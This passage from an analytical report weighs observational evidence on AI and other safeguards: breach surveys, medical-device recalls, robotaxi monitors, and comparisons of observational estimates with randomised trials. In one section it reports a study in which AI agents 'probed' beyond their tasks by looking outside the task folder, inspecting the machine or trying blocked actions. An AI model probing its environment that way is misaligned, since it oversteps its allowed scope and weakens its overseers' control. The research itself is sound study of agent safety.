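Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews staff at several hundred organisations that have recently had a data breach, and IBM analyses and publishes the results. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises the latest edition, which covers 602 organisations. About one in five had a breach of their own AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a system and what they can reach through it. The figure was 97% in the previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

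The 92% is the share of victims that went without the safeguard. The safeguard's effect depends on a different quantity, the share of organisations without it that became victims. To get from one to the other, an analyst has to know how common access controls are among all the organisations. If s is the share of victims that had controls and p is the share of all organisations that had them, then

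RR = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Here s is 8%. If p were also 8%, the risk ratio would be 1, and the 92% would only reflect how rare access controls are. If p were 5%, the ratio would be 1.65, and organisations with controls would have AI breaches more often than those without.

IBM puts p at 40%. The formula works only if this figure and the one in five have the same base. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full report, gives both as shares of all the breached organisations, with 21% as the exact figure for AI-related breaches. That is enough to reconstruct the table, rounded to whole organisations:

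| | AI-related breach | Other breach only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Without access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

About 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of those without. The ratio is 0.13, with an E-value of about 15. But it depends on ten organisations in one cell, and the sample was not random, so an ordinary confidence interval would mean little.

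The table includes only organisations that had a breach of some kind. If each is there because of a single breach, the table's odds ratio, (10/116)/(231/245) or 0.09, is the risk ratio for AI breaches divided by the risk ratio for other breaches. If organisations with AI access controls are careful in general and have half as many other breaches as those without, the true risk ratio for AI breaches would be about 0.05. If they have three times as many, perhaps because they are large and attractive targets, it would be about 0.27. They would need about eleven times as many other breaches for the controls to have no effect, so the selection of breached organisations probably does not explain the result by itself.

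The timing of the interviews is a more serious problem. The 40% refers to organisations that applied any access controls to AI, while the 92% refers to victims without "proper" ones, and the interviewees answered after the breach. Someone whose AI system has just been breached has good reason to say that its controls were not proper. Suppose the controls did nothing, so that 40% of victims had them, the same share as organisations in general. If four in five of those victims then called their controls inadequate, only 8% of all victims would be counted as having proper controls, which matches IBM's figure. This bias involves no confounder, so the E-value of 15 does not rule it out. Audit records from before the breaches would show how much of the ratio comes from hindsight.

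IBM's figures are also unadjusted. An organisation that controls access to its AI probably protects it in many other ways, and that general caution is the unrecorded choice most likely to make access controls look better than they are. The amount of AI in use could make them look worse, because an organisation with hardly any AI has little to control or breach, and so lowers the breach rate of the group without controls. In the 2025 edition, IBM acknowledged that the analysis omitted variables and that nobody can tell how much of the results they would explain.

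Teleport (2026), a company that sells software for managing identity and access, commissioned a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Among those whose AI systems had excessive permissions, 76% reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those who gave AI only the privileges it needed for the task. Because the survey also included leaders who reported no incident, these percentages are risks, and the risk ratio for limiting privileges is 0.22. However, the same person described both the permissions and the incidents, so hindsight could still affect the answers. The 59% of respondents who reported an incident also include some who only suspected one. Teleport counts 35% of all respondents as having a confirmed incident and 24% as having a suspected one. A leader who worries about an AI system's broad access may suspect it of causing an outage that another leader would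 blame on something else.

Teleport's report describes excessive access as more predictive of incidents than industry or maturity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. This ranks predictors rather than comparing organisations of the same industry and maturity, and Teleport's announcement mentions no such adjustment. The amount of work given to AI is a likely confounder. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others, according to Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), perhaps because they give AI more to do. If giving AI more work also leads them to give it broader access, limiting permissions would look more effective than it is.

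### Clinical validation and recalls of medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States often have some choice about how much clinical testing to do. Most of these devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 510(k) process, which does not require prospective testing on people. Two studies have examined whether makers recall untested devices more often. Here, clinical validation is the safeguard and a recall is the incident.

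In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) linked 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found recalls for 60 of them. They used logistic regression to model whether a device had any recall, adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the clinical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020 or later. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

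*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The last column below gives the estimate from the paper's model for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled risk within a year |
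|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

In the raw data, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Ren and colleagues found a smaller difference with a Bayesian Weibull regression, which estimates the time from authorisation to recall and so allows for how long each device has been on the market. The hazard ratio for devices with no information about a study was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. They treat this as evidence of a higher risk because their rule requires only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. By the more common 95% standard, the data are compatible with no difference.

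Some of the drop from the raw ratio may come from removing real confounding, since makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. The choice of prior also contributes. With more than 30 covariates and only 43 recalls, Ren and colleagues chose one that pulls weak associations towards zero, which would shrink a modest benefit of validation along with the noise.

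A third reason is that the model adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. Validation may prevent some of those problems, so adjusting for them can hide part of validation's benefit, as matching agents on the number of destructive commands did.

Each study also omits the other's strongest predictor of recalls. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and Ren and colleagues did not adjust for whether the maker was publicly traded. In Ren and colleagues' model, hardware multiplies the hazard of a recall by 4.45. If hardware were also twice as common among unvalidated devices as among validated ones, the Ding–VanderWeele bound would allow a bias factor of up to 1.63. A bias that large would reduce the estimate of 2.8 to about 1.7 and the lower end of its interval to 1.

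Even with both covariates in one model, it would be hard to tell whether validation prevents faults or more careful makers are just more likely to validate their devices. A company that pays for a clinical study probably also tests its software more thoroughly, writes clearer instructions and trains its customers better. Those unrecorded precautions are the most likely reason the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of validation. But a maker may also run a study because its device is unusually risky or novel, which would make validation look less useful than it is.

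Validation could also work by keeping bad devices off the market. If a maker abandons a device that fails its study, the device never appears in either data set, and the remaining validated devices are safer even though the study improved none of them. A regulator deciding whether to require validation should count that as a benefit, but these data cannot show how many devices makers abandoned.

Neither study adjusts for how widely hospitals use each device, and a fault is more likely to surface in a heavily used scanner than in a product that few hospitals have bought. Lee and colleagues found that recalls of unvalidated devices covered 12,193 units on average, compared with 6,523 for the others, so unvalidated devices may have been in wider use. Relying on public summaries causes another error, because a device with an unpublished validation study counts as unvalidated.

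The causes of the recalls could help separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical study might have caught, and 27 as physical or biochemical hazards, which a test of the algorithm's accuracy would probably have missed. If unvalidated devices had as large an excess of hazards as of errors, the gap in recalls would look more like a difference between makers. However, 27 hazard events are too few for a precise answer.

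### Robotaxis with and without safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025. For the first several months, an employee rode in nearly every car as a safety monitor, ready to stop it. Waymo had by then been carrying passengers for years without an employee on board. Tesla's crash rate was higher, so comparing the two companies makes the monitors look harmful.

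Tesla had reported 14 crashes by the end of January 2026, according to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). The news site Electrek estimated one crash every 57,000 miles, based on those crashes and roughly 800,000 paid miles. The most careful count for Waymo is in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. The IIHS found 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

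The two counts do not measure the same thing. Tesla's 14 include a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, while the IIHS counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Just 22% of the public-road crashes that self-driving companies had reported met that standard. Applying the same share to Tesla gives a rough correction:

| | Tesla, with monitors | Waymo, without monitors |
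|---|---|---|
| Miles | 0.8 million | 50 million |
| Crashes as published | 14 | 64 |
| Crashes per million miles as published | 17.5 | 1.3 |
| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | about 3.9 | 1.3 |

The ratio falls from almost 14 to 3. The lower figure is based on only about three police-reportable Tesla crashes, so chance alone would allow a ratio anywhere from about 0.6 to 9. The ratio may also be too low, because regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025, and the share of Tesla's reported crashes that are police-reportable may therefore be higher than 22%. The ratio could instead be too high if some of the crashes happened between paid trips, because the denominator leaves out those miles.

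Even if the ratio really is 3, it doesn't show that monitors cause crashes. Tesla used monitors because its system was newer and less proven, which is a case of confounding by indication. If the monitors prevented half of all crashes, Tesla's cars would have crashed six times as often as Waymo's without them. If the monitors prevented none, the figure would have been three times. Both possibilities fit the observed ratio, and the crash reports can't be used to distinguish them because they don't record how good Tesla's software was without a monitor.

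Matching cannot help, because the company determines the safeguard. Almost all of Tesla's cars in this period had a monitor, and none of the Waymo miles in the comparison did. Matching on the company would therefore leave almost nothing to compare, but without it the comparison also reflects differences in the companies' software, sensors, routes and years of operation. Matching on the city is also difficult. Tesla's miles were in Austin, where the IIHS estimated from a small sample that Waymo's crash rate was 4% above that of human drivers, compared with 76% below it in Phoenix.

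Waymo's supervised cars would be a better comparison for its driverless ones. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation. But companies do not have to report their mileage or whether a human driver was involved, and Waymo voluntarily reports mileage only for driverless operation, so the crash rate under supervision can't be calculated. The supervised miles also would not be a random sample, since a company has the most reason to supervise cars that are running new software or driving on unfamiliar streets.

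Tesla's Cybercab shows the same pattern within one company. The car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Two months later the model had been in eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them involved cars in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver on board. Comparing injuries with and without a test driver would make test drivers look dangerous, because Tesla had put them in the cars for the more dangerous driving. Without mileage for the trials and the service, nobody can calculate either rate.

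### Two hundred agents with identical tasks

One way to keep a safeguard from being used mainly on hazardous work is to give every agent the same work. Jiang and Colditz (2026) did this in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* with 200 agents built on nine models. Each agent completed the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, with the same files and tools. The design follows studies such as the Nurses' Health Study, which recorded whether nurses smoked and then tracked who became ill.

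The exposure in this study was the agent's own behaviour rather than a safeguard. Jiang and Colditz call it curiosity and define it as opening a file in the task folder that the task does not need. The instructions named the necessary files and neither required nor forbade opening the others. The outcome was probing, which means going beyond the assignment, for instance by looking outside the task folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the environment blocks. Agents showed curiosity in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 18%.

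The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when the agent had opened an unneeded file earlier in the task as when it had not (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and the number of commands the agent had already run. Jiang and Colditz estimate that, if the relationship is causal, preventing agents from opening unneeded files would prevent about 25% of probing (5% to 38%).

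Giving every agent the same tasks removes several of the problems in the other studies. No developer chose which agents would do the dangerous work, so neither the hazard nor the opportunity for an incident depended on anyone's private judgement. The logs were complete and no agent dropped out. The same rules scored every command, which limits detection bias, and a separate language model gave the same classification of probing in 98.4% of tasks. Curiosity counted only if it came before the probing, so nothing an agent did afterwards put it in the exposed group.

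The design does not account for why one agent opened an extra file and another, on the same model and task, did not. For example, an agent that is stuck because it cannot make sense of the data may look through the other files in the folder and then search the rest of the system, without the first step causing the second. Suppose being stuck makes probing five times as likely, and agents are stuck in half of the situations that follow curiosity but only an eighth of the others. The ratio of probing rates would then be (1 + 4 × 0.5)/(1 + 4 × 0.125), or 2.0, even if curiosity had no effect. The number of commands an agent has run is a poor measure of whether it is stuck.

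The agents' memory is another possible confounder. Each agent kept a notebook from one task to the next, so two agents on the same model could develop different habits. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, in a total of 641 tasks, or about nine each. Some of that concentration must come from the models, which the analysis adjusts for. The rest may come from something in an agent's early work that encouraged it both to open extra files and to look outside the folder. Treating the odds ratio as a risk ratio gives an E-value of 3.3 for the estimate but only 1.4 for the lower end of its interval. Jiang and Colditz say they cannot rule out unmeasured confounding.

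Jiang and Colditz's data on changes over time fit rather poorly with the idea that curiosity causes probing. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve. If it caused a quarter of all probing, that decline should have reduced probing from about 20% of tasks to 17%, but probing stayed between 17% and 19% throughout. They conclude that the risk would not go away by itself as curiosity fades. Alternatively, curiosity may never have been an important cause. It is hard to tell because the tasks came in a fixed order, so the effect of experience cannot be separated from the effect of the tasks. Later tasks may, for example, have given agents more reason to probe.

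The same paper followed a second cohort of 106 agents through 20 tasks and recorded how often each one examined the data before choosing a method of analysis, a habit that might protect against errors. For each standard deviation increase in checking on earlier tasks, the odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next task were 0.82 times as high (0.67 to 0.98), after adjustment for the model and the task. The ambiguity is the same as with the makers of medical devices, because checking may prevent errors or may be one sign of an agent that works carefully in other ways. An instruction to check the data would improve accuracy in the first case and might do little in the second.

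Jiang and Colditz argue that researchers must observe curiosity rather than assign it, because an agent told to explore is showing obedience instead. That is a fair objection to assigning the behaviour, but not to assigning a safeguard. They suggest limiting which files an agent can open, and in a test environment they could impose that limit on a random half of the agents. They would first need a different outcome measure, because the current definition of probing includes trying something that the environment blocks. An agent that merely tried to open a restricted file would therefore add to the incidents that the restriction was meant to prevent.

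## What happened when such estimates could be checked

Published comparisons of AI safeguards can rarely be checked against a randomised trial of the same safeguard, so most of the evidence on how wrong they may be comes from other fields. In cybersecurity, where firms choose their protections much as developers do, researchers have analysed the same data in two ways and got opposite answers. In advertising, job training and medicine, researchers have compared observational estimates (those made without random assignment) with trial results.

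### Security measures in Israeli firms

In 2020 and 2021 Israel's statistics bureau ran a compulsory survey of private firms that included detailed questions on cybersecurity. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 993 firms that knew of a government guide to cyber defence. Each firm reported which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months, and 46% reported that they had.

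In an ordinary regression, each extra security measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, even after adjustment for revenue, staff numbers, industry, cloud use and online sales. Firms that used all six of the most basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and a strong password policy, had a 9.5-percentage-point higher chance than firms that did not. Gandal and colleagues explain that attractive targets protect themselves more and that firms add protection after an attack. Detection may also contribute, because the survey counted attempted attacks that a firm's security staff had to deal with, and firms with better monitoring notice more of those.

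To get around these problems, they used an instrumental variable. This is something that changes how likely a firm is to have a safeguard but is otherwise unconnected with its incidents. It must share no causes with incidents, and it must affect them only through the safeguard. A lottery for free security software would qualify. If winners were 30 points more likely than losers to install the software and 6 points less likely to have an incident, the whole 6 points would come from the extra 30% who installed it. The software would therefore have cut their risk by 6/30, or 20 points. With V as the instrument, the general formula is

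effect = (E[Y | V = 1] − E[Y | V = 0]) / (E[Z | V = 1] − E[Z | V = 0])

The analyst doesn't need to know why any particular firm installed the software. The estimate applies to firms whose decision depended on the lottery, provided that winning didn't discourage any firm from installing it.

The instrument in the Israeli study was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the government guide, as 384 of the 993 did. After adjustment, these firms were 15.4 percentage points more likely to use all six basic measures, and the published estimates imply that they were about 5.8 points less likely to have an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 15.4 gives an estimated 38-point fall in the chance of an incident from using all six measures. For the riskiest firms, which were large, earned high revenues, sold online and used cloud services, the chance of an incident under the model is 80% without all six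 measures and 42% with them.

This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. The model also applies the same 38-point fall to every firm, so a firm with none of the listed risk characteristics would go from a 26% chance of an incident to an impossible −12%.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody randomly assigned firms to implement the guide. Gandal and colleagues interpret a "yes" as a sign that the firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the security measures. That is hard to accept, because 20 yes-or-no answers are a poor measure of how well a firm runs its defences. Two firms may both have antivirus software while only the vigilant one reads the alerts. Because the instrument changes adoption by only 15.4 points, the formula multiplies any effect vigilance has in other ways by about 6.5. If vigilance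 cut incidents by 3 points in other ways, that would account for half of the estimated benefit, and a cut of 5.8 points would account for all of it.

Among firms with all six measures, 47% of those that had implemented the guide had an incident, compared with 65% of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, since vigilant firms probably had the measures in place before the survey period and many of the others added them after an attack. But the same gap would appear if vigilant firms got more protection from the same measures. Gandal and colleagues also point out that some firms may have implemented the guide because of an attack, which would make the true benefit larger than their estimate. The survey can't show which error is bigger. The study gives good reason to distrust the positive sign in the ordinary regression, but it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

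### Firms before and after an attack

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) follows firms over time and gives more direct evidence that attacks lead to protection. It matched each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 to an organisation in the same narrow industry with a similar number of employees and no recorded attack. It then counted how many of five security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each organisation's products covered.

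In 2018, before the attacks, the firms that were later attacked averaged 1.54 functions and the others averaged 1.51. By 2022 the averages were 2.42 and 1.93. In four core product categories, including firewalls, the attacked group's average coverage rose from 1.31 to 1.91 while the other group's stayed at about 1.4. An analyst with only the 2022 data would find that attacked firms had broader protection. Matching on industry and size would not remove this difference, because every pair already matches on both.

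The true response may be larger, since some comparison firms may have had attacks they never disclosed. In 2018, the firms that were about to be attacked had protection at least as broad as that of the comparison firms, although one might expect it to be narrower if broader protection prevented attacks. This may be because a count of product types is a crude measure of security, or because likelier targets buy more protection.

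Dates also matter in studies of hospital security. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which American hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. They also cite a study that separated investments by date and found that hospitals that had invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

### Facebook advertisements

None of these cybersecurity studies had a randomised trial to check its estimates against. Facebook has run thousands of such trials for advertisers and keeps unusually detailed logs. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 of these trials, which measured 1,673 outcomes, to test whether matching could have replaced them.

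In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a share of the target audience, typically a tenth, who would never see the advertisement. The rest could see it, and typically 77% did. The random draw is a nearly perfect instrument because it is unrelated to people's habits and affects purchases only through the advertisement. Dividing the difference in purchases between the two groups by the share who saw the advertisement gives its effect on the people who saw it.

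Gordon and colleagues then set aside the randomised control group, as if there had been no experiment, and compared people who saw the advertisement with people in the same audience who did not. They had more than 5,000 covariates, including age, recent activity, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each person would respond. One method grouped people by propensity score, and the other, double machine learning, combined a model of who sees the advertisement with a model of who responds.

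The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the advertisement increased an outcome among those who saw it.

| Outcome | Trial | Propensity score | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

A lift of 29% is a risk ratio of 1.29, and a lift of 173% is a risk ratio of 2.73. By this rough measure, the ratios estimated with propensity scores were 1.6 to 2.3 times the trial ratios, and those estimated with double machine learning were 1.2 to 1.4 times the trial ratios. For comparison, the bias factor in the first hypothetical example, which had a hidden hazard, was 1.89. The double machine learning estimates still differed significantly from the trial results for three quarters of the 1,673 outcomes.

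The error came from how people came to see the advertisement. Those who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more. Facebook's auction also favours people who seem likely to respond, using information available at that moment, which the company doesn't keep for later analysis. Gordon and colleagues therefore call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Adjusting with the propensity score brought the estimate closer to the trial's for more than three quarters of outcomes, but it removed at least 80% of the error for only about one in ten.

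Errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when more of the audience had not seen the advertisement, which left a larger pool for comparison. Even in these cases, the average error was still high.

In Microsoft's test of a Windows feature, described earlier, the estimate from voluntary users had a smaller error in the same direction, exaggerating the benefit by a factor of 1.24 on the risk-ratio scale. A difference in the kinds of users is unlikely to explain this, because Young and Dillon limited the experimental result to people whose propensity scores occurred among both adopters and non-adopters in the observational data.

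### Job training

In the 1970s an American programme gave up to a year of training and support to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and former drug addicts. Organisers assigned places at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover the trial's result by regression. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his findings and reanalyses the data with modern methods.

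The trial showed that training raised men's annual earnings by $886. LaLonde's estimates varied widely, and many suggested that training had sharply reduced earnings. Training looked harmful because the trainees were much poorer to begin with. In 1975, before the programme, they earned about $3,000 on average, while the two survey groups averaged $14,000 and $19,000. Similarly, a safeguard looks weak when developers reserve it for hazardous agents, because those agents were already more likely to cause incidents.

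In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results from propensity scores. They used 185 trainees whose records also included earnings for 1974. The trial's effect for this group was $1,794, and the propensity score estimates came close to that figure. For years this looked like a success for matching.

Imbens and Xu applied a range of methods to the same trainees, using the same ten covariates each time. With the first survey as the comparison group, every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near $1,794. After they dropped people without a good counterpart, all the estimates centred on $1,911, the trial's result for the remaining trainees. When they followed the same procedure with the second survey, the trial's result for the remaining trainees was $306, but all the estimates were negative. The samples were so small that chance could explain that difference.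 Still, the methods gave similar estimates to one another with both surveys, so that similarity didn't show whether the estimates were right.

A placebo test gave a better warning. It estimates the effect of a treatment on something the treatment cannot have changed, here earnings in 1975. Every method produced a large negative estimate, whichever survey supplied the comparison group. The test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the covariates, so including them in the main analysis may fix the problem. But Imbens and Xu think it more prudent to conclude that the data do not support the assumption behind matching, and that the close results with the first survey may have given researchers false confidence.

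The estimates for individual trainees support this view. In the trial data, the predicted effect of training ranged from −$236 to $3,817, depending on a person's characteristics. With the first survey as the comparison group and no trimming, it ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. The average was still close to the trial's because large errors in both directions cancelled out. A company that used such an analysis to decide which agents need approval could be badly wrong about particular agents even if the overall risk ratio was right.

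### Drug trials

The most encouraging results come from medicine. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers copied the entry rules as closely as they could, followed patients from their first prescription, and matched them by propensity score on more than 100 characteristics. They registered every plan before looking at how the drugs related to the outcomes.

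The correlation between the trials' results and the matched estimates was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For the 29 trials with a usable published ratio, the median gap between the trial and the unmatched estimate was a factor of 1.31, and matching reduced it to 1.13. The matched estimate was closer to the trial's result than the unmatched one in 21 of the 29. For example, in LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after, compared with 0.87 in the trial itself. For two trials that were still running, the project produced its estimates before anyone knew the results, and both estimates agreed well with them.

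Some of the failures were serious. In IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the drug reduced flare-ups (a ratio of 0.85), but the matched estimate was 1.13, which suggested that the drug increased them. Neither result was plausibly due to chance alone.

Wang and Schneeweiss judged that 16 of the 32 studies had copied their trial closely. The correlation was 0.93 for those and 0.53 for the rest, although they classified the studies after seeing the results. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 of the pairs and found that three differences in design accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance: treatment that began in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; trials that made patients stop an earlier medicine at the start; and drugs that took a long time to work, which patients outside trials often stop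 taking too soon. IMPACT was one of the trials that made patients stop an earlier medicine. Stopping it can itself cause a short-term worsening, so the trial and the claims study may have measured different effects.

If that explanation is right, unrecorded confounders biased the estimates less than the failures suggest. But Heyard and colleagues used only 29 pairs to choose their three factors from 1,024 possible combinations, and they call the analysis exploratory. Wang and Schneeweiss say that design differences, chance and leftover confounding are hard to separate.

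In three other diabetes trials, the gap between the trial results and the matched estimates looks more like unrecorded confounding. The trials compared a new drug with a placebo. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary care, so for the matched estimates the researchers used patients on older, much cheaper drugs instead. They expected the two groups to differ in income and social position, which claims record poorly. The trials found essentially no effect, with ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, but the matched estimates were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, which made the new drug look protective in all three. Wealthier patients tend to be healthier, and matching on more than 100 other characteristics did not correct for the difference in wealth.

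The project also ran 35 checks similar to a placebo test, using outcomes where the researchers already knew roughly what to expect. The estimates met expectations in 83% of them. But the lung disease study that disagreed most with its trial passed its check, and five of the six studies that failed a check agreed well with their trials. The lung study's pass may mean that something other than confounding went wrong, but it does not mean that the main estimate was right.

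### Newer and broader reviews

RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that seemed possible to reproduce. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review. It covers 49 studies and 106 pairs of results, almost all about drugs, with each pair comparing a trial to an emulation of it. The correlation between the paired results was only 0.58. By one common standard, 79% of pairs agreed, meaning that chance could explain the difference between the two results. Among the 62 pairs in which researchers had copied the trial closely, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% agreed.

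On average, the observational ratios were 0.97 times those of the trials, so there was almost no overall bias. But this average combines errors in both directions, so a single estimate can still be far off. The observational ratios were 24% lower than the trials' for blood clots in the veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes, though few pairs concerned either. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, found a similar pattern. The median ratio between the two kinds of result was 0.92, but 43.2% of comparisons had what it classed as extreme differences, and 17.6% had significant differences in opposite directions.

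Nearly all the researchers in these tests could also look up the trial's result before they began. Wang and colleagues note that only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, and that even registration cannot rule out researchers leaving failed attempts unpublished. They cite an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational study was published before the trial. The observational studies overstated the effect on deaths by a factor of 1.31 on average. They may have been less carefully designed than recent ones, but the researchers had no trial result to aim for, and neither does anyone evaluating an AI safeguard today.

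### What carries over to AI safeguards

An analyst of deployment logs can copy some of what worked for drugs. Most of the RCT-DUPLICATE studies with good comparison groups compared new users of one drug with new users of another. The analyst could similarly compare shops that turned on human approval with shops that turned on an automatic filter in the same month. Both groups have decided that their agent needs some protection, so they differ less in hazard and caution than shops with and without a safeguard would. This comparison shows which safeguard works better, but not whether either is better than none. It will still be biased if developers prefer approval for their most dangerous agents.

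The drug studies had another advantage that is harder to reproduce. Insurance claims record diagnoses and earlier prescriptions, which are often the reasons a doctor chose a drug. An agent's log seldom records a developer's reasons for using a safeguard. Facebook's data had a similar weakness, since its thousands of covariates did not include the decisive ones. Overall, the tests give little support to the idea that more covariates mean less bias. About 100 were usually enough for the drug studies, more than 5,000 were not enough for Facebook, and the same ten produced both accurate and inaccurate estimates of the effect of job training.

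Facebook could have recorded the information its auction used because a computer made the choice, but a developer's private doubts about an agent may not be recorded in any system. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) shows that when software chooses partly at random, a platform can estimate effects despite unrecorded confounders if it logs what else it might have shown and the relative probabilities of those options.

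In the Facebook tests, errors were smaller when few people would have bought the product without the advertisement, because there was then little existing difference between the groups to correct. This favourable condition does not apply to safeguards, because a safeguard can only prevent incidents that would otherwise have happened, whereas an advertisement can create new purchases. A safeguard's benefit therefore depends on the baseline risk, which may differ between protected and unprotected deployments.

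An analyst also cannot apply a standard correction, because the direction of the error varied. Observational estimates made advertising look too effective and job training look harmful, while the errors for drugs went both ways. If a safeguard halves incidents, an error as large as the median one for matched drug studies would produce a risk ratio between 0.44 and 0.57, which would not change the decision to keep the safeguard. An error by a factor of 2, which is typical of the propensity score estimates at Facebook, could produce anything from 0.25 to 1. RCT-DUPLICATE accepted a trial only if insurance claims recorded the key confounders. Many AI logs would not meet that condition, so errors in AI comparisons are probably larger than those in RCT-DUPLICATE.

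One advantage of AI logs over LaLonde's data is their long, detailed history. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery players that passed its placebo tests convincingly, partly because it had six years of earnings from before the draw. An agent that has run for six months has 26 weeks of incident records. If matched shops had similar incident rates throughout the weeks before one of them adopted approval, and there were enough incidents to show a difference, a large and lasting hidden hazard is less likely. The test would miss a hazard that began when the safeguard was adopted.

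## Designs that do not need every reason on record

A shop's incident history can reveal a lasting hazard that nobody wrote down. So can incidents that the safeguard cannot prevent, which epidemiologists call negative control outcomes. Suppose some shops require staff to approve each cancellation the agent proposes, but staff don't see what the agent tells customers about delivery dates. Approval should not change how often those dates are wrong. If shops with approval give wrong dates 1.5 times as often as matched shops without it, the groups differ in some way that the covariates don't capture, and the comparison of cancellations is probably biased too.

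Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set two conditions for a negative control. The safeguard must not affect it, and the hidden factors that bias the main comparison must also influence it. Wrong dates meet the second condition if they come from the same confused customers and badly written instructions that lead to unwanted cancellations. Misprinted invoices would not, so finding equal numbers of them in both groups would be no evidence that the main comparison is unbiased. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, and only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias.

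A period when the safeguard cannot work can also serve as a control. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* compared about 140,000 vaccinated and unvaccinated people aged 65 and over in Manitoba. The vaccine appeared more effective before the influenza season, when there was hardly any influenza to prevent, than during it. Adjusting for key covariates and using propensity scores consistently raised the estimates.

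Dividing the main risk ratio by the control's risk ratio corrects the main result only if the hidden hazard biases both equally. In the first hypothetical example, the observed risk ratio was 0.94 because a hidden hazard gave the protected group 1.89 times the other group's underlying risk. If the hazard also made wrong dates five times as likely, the ratio for wrong dates would be 1.89 too, and 0.94/1.89 would give the true 0.5. If it only made wrong dates twice as likely, their ratio would be 1.33 and the corrected estimate 0.71. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call the assumption of equal bias restrictive and probably unrealistic.

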